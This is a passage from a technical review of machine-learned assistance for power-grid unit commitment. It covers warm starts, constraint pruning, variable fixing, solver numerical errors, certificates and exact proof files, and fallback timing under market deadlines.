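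If the proposer leaves out every line limit, the system just falls back to the conventional method, which starts with none. The conventional method took 4.9 rounds and 227 seconds on average, compared with 1.02 rounds and 80 seconds when a model chose the first set of limits. The deadline is a bigger worry than with a warm start, because if time runs out between rounds, the operator has a valid lower bound but may not have a schedule that respects the line limits.

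Choosing the limits may not require learning. When Xavier and colleagues enforced every limit that had mattered in any of 300 training cases, the average time was 91 seconds, not much worse than the 80 seconds with learned selection. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, 2026) turns this observation into a general criterion based on the effect of including an unnecessary limit. An unnecessary limit does not raise the cost of the schedule. So if enforcing every limit that bound in training produces a feasible schedule, that schedule is already the cheapest, and learned selection cannot lower its cost.

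Running an unnecessary generator, by contrast, burns fuel. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi found that using a fixed set of running generators left a cost gap of 4–12% on new cases. A pipeline that predicted the commitments, repaired them and solved a reduced problem cut the gap to 0.2–2.9% and ran 16 to 161 times faster than the full solve.

Their criterion is about computational effort, and unnecessary limits do add solving time. In Xavier and colleagues' tests, 14 unnecessary limits per hour of the schedule added about 10 seconds to an 81-second run. A learned selection can still save some time, but the fixed list is the obvious first thing to try, and it needs the same check afterwards.

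### Fixing decisions, and a misleading certificate

Now suppose the system fixes A off, as the model predicted, so only B can supply the demand. The solver returns B alone at $3,000, proves a lower bound of $3,000 and reports a zero gap. The proof is correct, but it shows that B alone is the cheapest schedule only when A is off, and this schedule costs 20% more than necessary.

A lower bound from the original problem exposes the loss. Relax A's on-off variable so that it can take any value u between 0 and 1, and let a be A's output in megawatts. A can produce at most 100u, so u is at least a/100, and the start-up cost of 500u is at least 5a. The total cost is therefore

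500u + 20a + 30(100 − a) ≥ 5a + 20a + 3,000 − 30a = 3,000 − 5a ≥ $2,500.

The last step holds because a is at most 100. The gap between the schedule's cost and this bound is $500, or 16.7% of that cost. The calculation is a linear program with no branching, so it takes little computing time even when the full problem takes a lot.

It can also raise false alarms, because a relaxation may be loose. If A could produce 200 MW, the bound would drop to $2,250, and even the best schedule, at $2,500, would show a gap of 10%. If the gap is large and there is time, the operator can release some of the fixed decisions and solve again.

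The "solver-preserving guarantees" in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper can therefore cover only the constraints, not the cost.

Fixing can also leave no feasible schedule. In one test, Xavier and colleagues trained a classifier for each decision and applied its predictions without first checking its accuracy. This made the problem infeasible in 76% of cases. When they kept only classifiers that had done well on held-out training cases, no case became infeasible. The predictions then settled 94% of on-off decisions, either directly or by tying one hour to the next. Together with the learned choice of line limits, this made the solver 10.2 times faster than the conventional method, and no schedule had a gap above 0.08%. Both tests used the same type of classifier, so the difference came from leaving out the unreliable ones.

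### A finished schedule, checked and repaired

The proposer has the most influence when it supplies every on-off decision and no solver looks for alternatives. Software checks the constraints, and a linear program sets the outputs. A schedule that passes is feasible, but the check gives no bound on its cost. In the example, "B alone" passes at $3,000 without being compared with A.

Most raw schedules fail, so designers add repair rules. Za'ter and colleagues' program first corrects any run or stop that is too short. It then switches on the cheapest available generators until there is enough capacity and ramping ability in every hour, switches off unneeded expensive ones, and runs the linear program. Finally, it trims the beginning and end of runs in which a generator hardly contributes. The guarantee doesn't depend on these rules as long as an independent check follows them, because they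 then count as part of the proposer.

Another option is to reuse complete past schedules. Fritz and colleagues tested an existing method that takes the schedules from the 50 most similar past cases, solves the linear program for each and keeps the cheapest feasible one. It found a feasible schedule for all 525 test cases. The gap averaged 5.4% but reached 90% in the worst case.

(An operator could also accept only the first few hours of a proposed schedule, which makes sense only with a fallback that can take over from there.)

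### What happened on the EPRI benchmark

The competition allows some comparison of these options on the same data. EPRI ran it from 3 November to 9 March, with cases based on the Irish power system (EPRI 2026). The full system has 51 thermal generators, 15 hydro plants, 13 batteries and a pumped-storage plant. According to Za'ter and colleagues, 123 teams made more than 2,300 submissions.

The main results in *Learning to Fix*, a mean gap of 0.48% and a mean speed-up of 20.8 times, come from a version that predicts each decision from similar past cases. The team's winning entry used CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. In the same study, the CatBoost version was faster (52.7 times) and had a smaller mean gap (0.33%), but it found a feasible schedule in 98.1% of the 525 cases, compared with 99.81% for the similar-cases version, which is about ten failures instead of one.

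The system uses two thresholds for each generator to decide which predictions to fix. It fixes the generator off when the predicted probability of running is below the lower threshold, fixes it on when the probability is above the upper one, and leaves the decision to the solver in between. To set the thresholds, a program starts by fixing nearly everything, then checks whether each validation case still allows a schedule within 1% of the minimum cost. If not, it finds a small group of fixed decisions that would have to be free and widens the gap between the thresholds to free them. It stops when every validation case passes. A wrong prediction therefore matters only to the extent that it would raise the cost or make the schedule infeasible.

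The 1% tolerance is guaranteed only for the validation cases. On the test cases, the worst gap was 6.63%. A much simpler rule, which fixes only decisions with a predicted probability below 1% or above 99%, kept the worst gap to 1.13% and was feasible every time, but it was only 4.1 times faster. The simpler rule may be the better choice when a bad schedule is expensive and a fallback is slow.

The 20.8-fold speed-up is an average of the speed-ups on individual cases. Average solving time fell from 60 to 4.7 seconds, a factor of 12.8, and the longest run fell from 947 to 96 seconds. An operator with a deadline would care most about the longest run.

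Fritz and colleagues measured the gaps against a lower bound for the original problem, so their figures avoid the error in the two-unit example. But the bound came from running the full solver, which is the work the method is supposed to avoid. An operator who receives a schedule after five seconds does not yet know its gap. The operator could get a weaker bound quickly from the relaxation, or run the full problem on a second machine and track its bound as it rises.

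The fourth paper, by Za'ter and colleagues, is useful because it switches the stages on and off separately. Repair alone raised the share of feasible schedules from 31.6% to 100%. Its median cost was 0.25% above that of the HiGHS solver, and it took 0.16% of the solving time. The full pipeline, with repair, a warm start and fixing, was also feasible in every case, with a median cost 0.07% above that of HiGHS, and took 1.46% of the time. About a fifth of its schedules were cheaper than the solver's, which is possible because HiGHS was allowed to stop at an optimality gap of 0.25%. These cost differences are relative to HiGHS's schedules, so they don't prove how close the pipeline came to the minimum possible cost.

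In that paper, only 77.6% of cases were feasible with a warm start but no repair or fixing, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. A warm start leaves the problem unchanged, so a solver that runs to completion should return a feasible schedule every time. Za'ter and colleagues give no reason for the result. Perhaps the solver's problem did not exactly match the dispatch program that later tested the schedules. The result is a good reason to check the finished schedule separately, even when the interface is supposed to be harmless.

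Warm starts are also 17 to 19 times faster there on the same solver, a far better result than in Pramita and O'Sullivan's paper. A likely reason is the looser stopping rule. The solver can stop almost at once if the starting schedule is within 0.25% of the first lower bound, whereas Pramita and O'Sullivan required 0.1%. They also left out the hydro plants and storage.

### Where learning made a difference

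Pramita and O'Sullivan compared a learned policy with merit order, the simple rule of switching on the cheapest generators first. They gave each method's schedules to the solver first as a warm start and then as a source of fixed decisions. They fixed only "off" decisions, because also fixing the "on" decisions had raised costs by 1.6% in a pilot test. They measured excess cost against the best schedule that any unrestricted run found.

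| How the proposal entered | Speed-up | Mean excess cost | Worst excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 1.0 | 2.37% | 53.8% |
| Warm start from merit-order rule | 1.1 | 0.10% | 2.6% |
| Warm start from learned policy | 1.1 | 0.07% | 2.9% |
| Fixing by merit-order rule | 4.0–13.4 | 2.9–4.7% | 26–37% |
| Fixing by learned policy | 3.8–8.5 | 0.10–0.25% | 1.1–5.5% |

The rule was almost as good as the learned policy for a warm start, but much worse at choosing which decisions to fix. This makes sense because the solver can revise any part of a starting schedule but not a fixed decision, so the proposer has to identify which of its own predictions are reliable. A policy trained by trial and error alone had high confidence in only 5% of decisions, and fixing those made the solver slower.

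The training method also mattered. One policy only imitated the solver's schedules. The policy in the table began the same way, then practised on the same training cases and was penalised for the consequences of its own decisions. When both fixed the same number of decisions at the strictest threshold, their average excess costs were close (0.10% for the practised policy and 0.15% for the imitator), but their worst cases were 1.1% and 8.9%. At the next threshold, the worst cases were 4.5% and 27.9% respectively. The practised policy's 1.1% came at its slowest setting, with a speed-up of 3.8 times. At a speed-up of 8.5 times, its worst case was 5.5%.

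### What the benchmark leaves out

All these results come from a system without a transmission network. If the proposer wrongly fixes one generator off there, the solver can use any other with spare capacity. On a real grid, one generator may be the only one that can relieve an overloaded line, so the same error would presumably make more cases infeasible. Still, fixing worked well in Xavier and colleagues' cases, which included line limits and outages, once they had removed the unreliable classifiers.

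Demand, wind and sun are also known exactly for all 72 hours, which favors schedules with little spare capacity. On Pramita and O'Sullivan's cases, the solver typically kept 3% more capacity running than demand required, while their best policies kept 16–17% more. The difference counts as waste in the benchmark, but some of it would serve as reserve when a forecast is wrong.

The generators' costs and technical data are the same in all 2,621 cases, and only demand, weather and the initial state change. In a market, companies submit new offers every day, and plants break down. The cases therefore don't test how well a model that has learned which plants are usually cheap handles those changes.

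EPRI, however, presented the competition as a test of AI for production cost models, which simulate how a power system would run. It hoped that faster solving would let long-term studies cover more scenarios. No power station has to follow the schedules in such a study, so an occasional schedule that costs 5% too much only makes a result slightly less accurate.

The speed-ups in the next table come from different test systems, solvers and stopping rules, so they give only a rough idea of how much time each option can save. The guarantees depend on the solver working correctly on the problem it receives.

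| Option | Time saved | Guarantee kept for the original problem | Extra check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 1.1–1.5 times faster at a 0.1% tolerance (Pramita and O'Sullivan; Xavier and colleagues); 17–19 times at 0.25% (Za'ter and colleagues) | Feasibility and lower bound | Compare the finished schedule with the original constraints |
| Search hints | Not measured in these studies | Feasibility and lower bound | As for a warm start; also confirm that the variables' bounds are unchanged |
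| Constraint pruning, with violated limits restored | 2.8 times faster (Xavier and colleagues) | Lower bound at every stage; feasibility once no omitted limit is violated | Test every omitted limit after each solve; fallback if time runs out between rounds |
| Variable fixing | 3.8–8.5 times faster (Pramita and O'Sullivan); 20.8 times (Fritz and colleagues) | Feasibility only | Lower bound from the original problem; fallback if no schedule remains |
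| Finished schedule, checked and repaired | About 600 times faster (Za'ter and colleagues, repair only) | Feasibility only, if the schedule passes | Test every constraint after repair; separate lower bound; fallback if the schedule fails |

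## How far the solver's answer can be trusted

Every guarantee in the table above assumes that the solver works correctly. When a vendor or colleague calls a solver's answer "certified", they can mean one of three things. The first is only that the vendor has tested the solver on thousands of problems. The second is that the solver produces a certificate with each answer, which another program can use to confirm that answer. The third is that someone has formally proved that this checking program never accepts a wrong answer. With testing alone, the trusted base (everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold) includes the whole solver. Certificates replace the solver in the trusted base with a much smaller checker, and a formal proof removes most of the remaining doubt about that checker.

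The grid operators whose documents name a solver use well-tested commercial ones. MISO used IBM's CPLEX when Chen and colleagues described its market in 2015. Slides for a conference of the US energy regulator, FERC (2020), describe running CPLEX and Gurobi side by side and taking the first answer to reach the tolerance, or the best one at the time limit. Stopping at the first answer saves time but gives up the chance to compare the two. Ireland's market operator, SEMO, could choose between CPLEX and a solver from the engineering company ABB, according to its *Market Operator Solver Policy* (2013). SEMO's *Solver Choice in the SEM* includes a disclaimer that the presenters did not fully know how either solver worked internally.

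European rules require the power exchanges to publish a detailed description of the algorithm that sets day-ahead prices. PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024) is 83 pages long. Outsiders can use it to understand the method, but not to confirm that a particular run was correct.

Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that, for problems with yes-or-no variables, the company is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal". *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) reports that virtually all solvers for mixed-integer programs use rounded arithmetic and cannot produce certificates that others could verify.

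### Witnesses

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust that y is correct. A certifying algorithm, as McConnell and colleagues define it, also returns a witness, or certificate, w. A small checker reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is the right answer for x.

The first example is a network whose nodes must each be coloured red or green so that every link joins two different colours. If such a colouring exists, it is the witness. Otherwise, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links, because colours cannot alternate all the way around such a loop. A checker for either witness takes a few lines of code.

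Witnesses also make testing much more powerful. A conventional test needs an input whose correct answer is already known, so it covers few of the cases that matter, whereas every run of a certifying program is also a test. Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, adopted the idea after they found a bug in their own software library.

A grid solver can report that a schedule is feasible, that no feasible schedule costs less than some bound, or that no feasible schedule exists. The schedule itself proves feasibility. In a linear program, dual prices prove the bound, as in the two-generator dispatch example. Infeasibility is proved by a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combines the constraints into an obvious contradiction.

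Suppose demand in that example rises to 150 MW, while A can still supply at most 80 MW and B at most 60 MW. Write the constraints so that they all point the same way:

a + b ≥ 150

−a ≥ −80

−b ≥ −60

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding them up cancels the left sides and leaves 0 ≥ 10, so no dispatch can meet the demand. The three multipliers form the Farkas vector (1, 1, 1). A checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the left sides cancel and that the right side is positive. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) points out that the checker can use exact fractions even if the solver that found the multipliers used rounded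 arithmetic.

A mixed-integer program needs a longer witness, because the solver divides it into branches and discards most of them. Each discarded branch needs its own dual prices or Farkas vector, and there may be millions of branches.

### How an "off" generator can produce power

Computers normally store about 16 significant digits of a number, so small errors build up over a long calculation and a solver has to allow for them. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi by default accepts a constraint that is violated by up to 0.000001 and treats a variable as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of one. These tolerances are the same whatever units the model uses, so the physical violation they allow depends on the units. A violation of 0.000001 is one watt if the model uses megawatts and one kilowatt if it uses gigawatts, and both are too small to matter to a grid.

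The trouble comes when a large constant multiplies a small error. To make sure that a generator produces nothing when it is off, a modeller often writes

p ≤ M × u,

where p is the output in megawatts, u is 1 for on and 0 for off, and M is a constant at least as large as the generator's capacity. Suppose the modeller carelessly sets M to 1,000,000. In the relaxation, u can take any value between 0 and 1, and a start-up cost gives the solver a reason to make u as small as possible. If the generator is to supply 1 MW, the cheapest choice is u = 1/1,000,000 = 0.000001. The solver treats that as zero and accepts it. The generator is now "off" and producing 1 MW, and a start-up that should cost $20,000 has cost two cents. At the limit of the tolerance, the generator could produce 10 MW. Fifty generators with the same fault could account for 500 MW of supply that does not exist.

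In modelling software this is called "trickle flow", which AIMMS's *Integrality Focus* explains. The best remedy is a smaller constant. If M is the generator's real capacity of 400 MW, the same u of 0.000001 allows only 400 watts. A tighter tolerance also helps, but Gurobi warns that it cannot remove the effect entirely.

An independent check has to round u to 0 or 1 before it tests anything. If it tests p ≤ M × u with the solver's own value of u, it repeats the solver's mistake. After rounding, a linear program can recompute the outputs. Either another generator supplies the missing megawatt or the schedule is infeasible.

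Large penalty constants cause a different problem. Many grid models allow unserved demand or overloaded lines at a very high price, so that the solver can always return a solution. The objective then mixes fuel costs of perhaps $20 with penalties of $100,000 or more. Gurobi warns that large multipliers in the objective make it much harder for the solver to find valid dual prices, and recommends keeping a model's constraint coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

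An experiment in Gurobi's documentation multiplied the columns of one linear program by random factors, which is equivalent to changing the units of each variable and should leave the optimal value unchanged. With factors of up to a thousand, the solver found the same optimum. With factors of up to ten million, it reported the same value but warned of a constraint violation of 839,220. With factors of up to a hundred million, it stopped almost at once and reported the problem as "infeasible or unbounded". Gurobi doesn't regard this as a bug, since a fixed tolerance allows a different amount of error after a change of units, but an engineer who relied on the solver's report would still have received a wrong answer.

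### How often solvers are wrong

Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, measured how often rounding errors cause a solver to make wrong decisions. They ran a simplified version of SCIP, an open-source academic solver, and then used exact arithmetic to check each decision to discard a branch or accept a solution. On 57 problems that previous researchers had classed as easy, 40 of about 20 million decisions were wrong. These errors affected two problems. The final answer to one was still correct, and the other was off by about one part in 40 billion.

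The 50 problems in their other set were numerically difficult by design, with wide ranges of coefficients. Only about 0.005% of decisions were wrong, but they affected 25 of the 50 problems, and some of the final answers were badly wrong:

| Problem | SCIP's answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| aim-200 | Infeasible | Feasible, with an optimum of 200 |
| ns1866531 | Optimum of 0 | Optimum of 10 |
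| alu10_1 | Optimum of 86; infeasible after reordering | Infeasible |

For aim-200, a feasible problem, the solver processed 7,414 end points of the search and made one mistake, which led it to report the problem as infeasible. For alu10_1, the answer depended on the order in which the file listed the variables and constraints. Making the tolerance a thousand times tighter removed many of the errors but made the search longer.

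These results come from one solver with its more advanced techniques switched off, so the rates may not apply to commercial software. Other evidence also suggests that wrong answers are rare and concentrated in awkward problems. MIPLIB 2017, the standard collection of test problems, labels 193 problems as numerically troublesome, partly because different solvers disagreed about them. When Hojny and colleagues compared two versions of SCIP, they excluded 1 of 1,047 runs on linear problems and 36 of 845 runs on nonlinear problems because the results were numerically inconsistent.

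Solvers also give wrong answers because of ordinary bugs, not just rounding. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) describes a tool that repeatedly simplifies a problem on which a solver fails, as long as the failure persists. The tool contributed to 24 of 51 documented bug fixes in SCIP.

Whether unit commitment is one of the easy problems or one of the awkward ones probably depends on how carefully the engineers wrote the model. *Real-world hydro-power unit-commitment* describes scheduling a chain of hydro plants along a valley, where numerical errors were one reason that real cases came out as infeasible. An exact solver and cleaner data fixed the infeasibility those errors caused.

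Rounding usually affects cost much less than the gap tolerance that operators choose. A gap of 0.1% on a $10 million schedule is $10,000. SEMO acknowledged in its study that, with time limits and gap tolerances, "we are always comparing sub-optimal solutions".

The consequences of a wrong answer depend on which claim is wrong. If the solver wrongly reports that a schedule is feasible, a separate check of the finished schedule catches the error. If it wrongly reports infeasibility, the system only switches to the fallback. Neither protection catches a lower bound on cost that is too high, so a schedule can pass every test and show a small gap while customers pay too much. An operator can therefore have a strong safety guarantee with an ordinary commercial solver, but that solver is not enough to guarantee anything about cost.

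### Repairing a lower bound

The remedy that needs the least computation is a method Neumaier and Shcherbina published in 2004. Dual prices are guaranteed to give a valid bound only if they satisfy their own constraints exactly. Rounded prices usually violate those constraints slightly, and the method corrects for the violations.

Go back to the dispatch with 100 MW of demand, where the true minimum is $2,200. The correct dual prices are $30 for demand and $10 for A's capacity. Suppose the solver returns $30.0001 for demand because of rounding. The bound then seems to be

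30.0001 × 100 − 10 × 80 = $2,200.01,

which is impossible, because a dispatch costing $2,200 exists. The prices break the rule that the demand price minus a unit's capacity price may not exceed the unit's cost. For A, 30.0001 − 10 is more than 20, and for B, 30.0001 is more than 30. Each is too high by 0.0001, so the repair raises both capacity prices by that amount. The new bound is

30.0001 × 100 − 10.0001 × 80 − 0.0001 × 60 = $2,199.996.

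This is a true lower bound, and the correction lowered it by only 1.4 cents. A computer can make the correction in ordinary arithmetic if it rounds every step in the direction that lowers the bound.

The correction multiplies each error by the limit on a variable, so it needs finite limits. If B had no maximum output, the repaired bound would be minus infinity. Without exact arithmetic, Hoen and Gleixner could confirm 94% of decisions on the easy problems and 99.7% on the difficult ones. On easy problems with variables without limits, the share confirmed fell to 65%. Grid models should suit the method well, because every generator has a maximum output.

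Even when a learned model has fixed some decisions, an operator could get a trustworthy bound by applying the repair to the relaxation of the original problem.

### Exact solvers and proof files

SCIP 10.0, which its developers described in November 2025, is the first version with a mode that solves linear problems with yes-or-no variables exactly, with no tolerances. Because using exact fractions everywhere would be far too slow, the program solves a relaxation in ordinary arithmetic, repairs the bound, and calls an exact linear solver if the repair fails. In effect, the result of the fast arithmetic is an untrusted proposal.

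Exact solving is still slow. Hojny and colleagues ran three versions of SCIP on a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit. Of the 350 runs that at least one version solved, ordinary SCIP solved 342 and the exact mode solved 161. On the runs that every version solved, ordinary SCIP averaged 118 seconds and the exact mode averaged 798. About half of that slowdown came from the exact mode not yet having some of ordinary SCIP's features. With those features switched off in ordinary SCIP, the exact mode was 3.6 times slower.

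A sevenfold slowdown would use up more than half of MISO's time limit even on cases without transmission constraints. The benchmark may overstate the slowdown for a grid operator, though, because the exact mode has to close the gap to zero, while an operator could stop at 0.1%.

An exact solver can still contain bugs, and Hojny and colleagues consider it currently impossible to formally verify a program as complex as SCIP. Instead, they have SCIP write a proof file in a format called VIPR, which *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduced for this purpose. The file contains the problem in exact numbers, the solution, the claimed bounds and a list of derivations. Each derivation may use one of three rules: adding up constraints with suitable multipliers, rounding a constraint's limit when everything else in the constraint is a whole number, or combining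 two cases that cover every possibility.

The version of the example in which unit B must produce at least 30 MW whenever it runs shows what such a proof looks like:

1. Assume that B is off. Then a + b ≥ 100, −a ≥ −80 and −b ≥ 0, which add up to 0 ≥ 20. This case is impossible.
2. Assume that B is on. Then b ≥ 30, so the cost is 20a + 30b = 20(a + b) + 10b ≥ 2,000 + 300 = $2,300.
3. B is either off or on, so every feasible schedule costs at least $2,300.

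A checker can follow each line without knowing how the solver found it. Real proofs are much longer. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) gives figures for one case of Chvátal's conjecture, a problem about families of sets. The solver split the problem into 38 parts, each with its own proof file, because a single file from a continuous run would have exceeded a terabyte, too much for the checker. Writing the proof raised the total solving time from about 5 hours to 11.5, and the files took up 14 gigabytes. Checking them took only 33 minutes of processor time.

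SCIP's proof file has a gap that matters for power systems. Before branching, the solver simplifies the problem in a step called presolving, and the file covers only the simplified problem. The solver can also confirm that the final schedule is feasible in the original problem, but the lower bound still depends on presolving having been correct. A separate method can certify presolving when every variable is a yes-or-no decision and all the data are whole numbers, but it doesn't apply to unit commitment, which also has continuous outputs. An operator who wanted a complete proof would have to switch presolving off and accept an even slower solve.

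The checker can itself be formally proved correct. The developers of one version of the VIPR checker verified it with HOL4, a type of program also used to check mathematical proofs. Verified checkers can be fast, but their speed varies a lot. *PBLean* (2026) compares two of them for problems with only yes-or-no variables. On the same proof, one took less than a second and the other about 200 seconds.

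Proof files are therefore realistic for audits, although they are too slow for most market deadlines. An operator could re-solve a sample of past days exactly and compare the certified bounds with those the commercial solver reported. This would also show whether the operator's model is one of the awkward ones.

Researchers can also write a checker for a single problem. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026) treated the conventional solver HiGHS as an untrusted proposer, just as one would treat a neural network. HiGHS searched for a solution to a benchmark problem, and a separate program confirmed the answer with whole-number arithmetic on the original coefficients, without relying on HiGHS's report of success.

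### What a local solver shows

Everything so far concerns linear constraints. The usual solvers for the full alternating-current equations are local. They stop as soon as the local optimality conditions hold, which can happen at a local minimum that isn't the global one, or at a point that isn't even a local minimum. The solver's report therefore shows at most that the setting satisfies the equations within tolerance and meets the local optimality conditions.

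Suppose voltage limits allow a plant to run at 10–30 MW or at 60–100 MW but nowhere in between, and each megawatt from it adds $20 to the system's cost. A local solver that starts at 80 MW moves down to 60 MW, which adds $1,200, and stops because a slightly lower output breaks a voltage limit and a slightly higher one costs more. A local solver that starts at 20 MW moves down to 10 MW, which adds only $200, yet both solvers report success.

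A convex relaxation can be used to distinguish the two. It replaces the nonconvex set of settings with a larger convex one, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Here the relaxation could allow any output from 10 to 100 MW, which gives a lower bound of $200 on the cost. The setting at 10 MW costs exactly $200, so it is a global optimum. The setting at 60 MW has a gap of $1,000 between its cost and the bound.

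As with linear relaxations, a gap may mean only that the relaxation is loose. The operator would then need to tighten it or branch.

A local solver may fail to find a feasible setting even when one exists, because success can depend on the starting point. If the relaxation is infeasible, however, no feasible setting exists, because the relaxation allows every setting that the original problem allows.

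The dual solutions of this kind of relaxation can be used to check its bound, much as dual prices can for a linear program. Proof files are less advanced for nonlinear problems. SCIP's exact mode accepts only linear problems, and its developers had to exclude a much larger share of nonlinear runs because the results were inconsistent. For alternating-current problems, a designer can reasonably promise that a separate program has checked the equations and limits. A promise about cost should come with the bound from a named relaxation.

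### Learned solutions that carry their own bound

Since a bound is valid no matter where the dual prices came from, a neural network can supply those too. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, train one network to propose a dispatch and another to propose dual prices. The money wasted by the dispatch is at most the gap between its cost and the lower bound given by the prices. If the gap is within the user's chosen tolerance, the system returns the dispatch. Otherwise it calls a conventional solver.

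They had good reason to check every case, because earlier studies had found that networks for this task could have an average gap below 1% and still be off by more than 100% in the worst case.

For this to work, both proposals have to satisfy their constraints. The first network predicts an output within each generator's limits. If the total falls short of demand, a formula moves every generator the same fraction of the way towards its maximum. If the total is too high, the formula moves them towards their minimums. The program then calculates the line flows and records any overload.

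The second network predicts a price for demand and prices for the line limits, and a formula fills in the remaining prices. In the two-generator example, a predicted demand price of $25 would give A a capacity price of $25 − $20 = $5 and B a capacity price of zero, because B's cost is above $25. These prices give a lower bound of $2,100. A proposed dispatch that costs $2,400 would have a gap of $300, or 14% of the bound, so the system would call the solver. The formula is essentially Neumaier and Shcherbina's repair, applied to a network's errors rather than to rounding errors.

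Training is simple because the gap itself measures how well the two networks are doing, so nobody has to solve thousands of cases first to give them correct answers to imitate. Klamkin and colleagues also tried a variant that penalized only the part of the gap above 1%. They tested both versions on 240,000 new cases for each of three models of the European grid. The table shows how many times faster the whole system was than the conventional solver, including the time for cases it had to pass on.

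| Grid model | Training | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 nodes | Whole gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 nodes | Excess above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 nodes | Whole gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 nodes | Excess above 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 nodes | Whole gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 nodes | Excess above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The speed depends almost entirely on how rarely the system needs the solver. On the largest grid, the networks handled all 240,000 cases in 0.64 seconds, compared with 711 seconds for the solver. If the cases sent to the solver were of average difficulty, the figures imply that it received about 1% of all cases at a tolerance of 0.5%, and at most about 0.02% at a tolerance of 1%. The 1.9 in the table comes from a mismatch between the training target and the tolerance. Networks trained only to bring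 the gap down to 1% often failed a 0.5% test, so the solver still had to do about half of the original work.

The cost guarantee holds for any pair of networks, including badly trained ones, but it doesn't ensure that every line stays within its limit. Line limits in this model are soft, with a penalty of 150,000 per unit of overload. An avoidable overload produces a large gap, because the penalty raises the cost of the dispatch. But when demand is so high that even the cheapest dispatch overloads a line, that dispatch still has a small gap and passes the check. An operator who needs firm line limits has to check them separately.

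The method also relies on the problem being a linear program, in which the bound from the best dual prices equals the minimum cost. Unit commitment lacks this property. In the example where B had a minimum output, the best schedule still had a gap of 4.3% with the best prices, so a system with a 1% tolerance would have called the solver every time.

The speed-ups were also measured on large batches, comparing a graphics processor with 24 conventional processors. The conventional solver needed only about 0.07 seconds of processor time per case on the largest grid, so an operator who calculates one dispatch every five minutes would gain almost nothing. The gain would be large for an analyst who simulates 10,000 scenarios for the next day. When the gap is too wide, the system has to run the full solver after the networks, so its slowest case takes slightly longer than it would with the solver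 alone.

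## Providing a fallback that finishes in time

Rejecting a bad proposal is harmless only if a trusted answer still arrives before the deadline. Suppose a grid operator has 20 minutes for each commitment run. A trained model fixes some of the decisions, leaving a smaller problem that the solver finishes in 4 minutes, compared with 15 for the full problem. If the smaller problem has no feasible schedule, the operator knows by minute 4, starts the full solve and has a schedule at minute 19.

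The assisted solve succeeds nearly every day, so the operator seems to have 16 minutes to spare and uses some of them to model the network in more detail. The assisted solve now takes 6 minutes, but the full solve takes 25. This causes no problem until the checker rejects a proposal. The full solve then misses the deadline, as it would have even if it had started at minute 0. The guarantee that covers every proposer no longer holds, because it assumed a fallback that could take over whenever necessary.

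### How saved time turns into larger models

Operators use faster solving to run larger models. Chen, Pan and Holzer (2019), in *On Improving Efficiency of Electricity Market Clearing Software*, describe how MISO cut its day-ahead window from six hours in 2005 to three in November 2016, while adding a market for reserves and a southern region. They present warm starts and screening line limits as ways to make more complicated market models practical. Gisin, Gu and David (2017), in *Factors Impacting Large-scale Security Constrained Unit Commitment Performance*, report that operators wanted to add many more features, and that software speed sometimes determined how a market was designed.

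One such feature is a detailed model of combined-cycle plants, whose gas and steam turbines can run in several configurations. Chen (2019), in *MISO R&D on Improving the Efficiency of Market Clearing Software*, tested it on 99 cases. Starting from scratch, the solver CPLEX took 1.91 times as long as with the existing model, and four cases still had a gap of 99% after 1,800 seconds. Running four solves in parallel, some starting from a repaired earlier schedule, cut the ratio to 1.12 and left no large gaps at the time limit. An operator that adopted the new model because of this faster result could no longer rely on a single conventional solve as its fallback.

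A warm start can create the same dependence, even though it leaves the problem unchanged. *Unit Commitment Predictor With a Performance Guarantee* (2023) gave a solver 700 seconds for a version of unit commitment with some nonlinear constraints. Without a learned starting point, the solver still had a large gap at the limit, and its schedule was much more expensive than with one. An operator with that time limit would therefore need the proposer every day. When the solver had enough time to finish, a learned start made it 1.7 times faster on average.

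Europe's power exchanges allowed more calculation time instead. According to the software company N-SIDE, the exchanges and grid operators concluded in 2021 that their pricing algorithm could not handle 15-minute trading intervals without major upgrades and more time to run. The Market Coupling Steering Committee (2024) approved increasing the calculation time from 17 minutes to 30, and the 15-minute intervals started on 1 October 2025.

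Before enlarging a model, an operator can time the full solve on its hardest past days with every form of help switched off. Ordinary logs may not contain these times. Under the standard settings in ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026), which covers the day-ahead market in most of Texas, each solve starts from the result of the last run. That result serves as a proposal even though it isn't learned, so the logged times include its benefit.

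### Rejections on the hardest days

A proposer trained on past schedules is most likely to fail on a day unlike those in its training data, such as one with extreme cold or several broken plants. Those days also tend to be hard for the solver, because more lines reach their limits. Chen and colleagues report that MISO had such days in the cold weather of January 2014, though the many financial bids also added to the difficulty. MISO posted its results late 11 times between 2012 and 2014, by 31 minutes on average.

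Reliability depends heavily on how often these two failures overlap. Suppose the checker rejects the proposal on 5% of days, and the full solve is too slow on 5% of days. If the two were independent, the operator would miss the deadline on 0.25% of days, or about once a year. If they always fell on the same days, the operator would miss it about 18 times a year.

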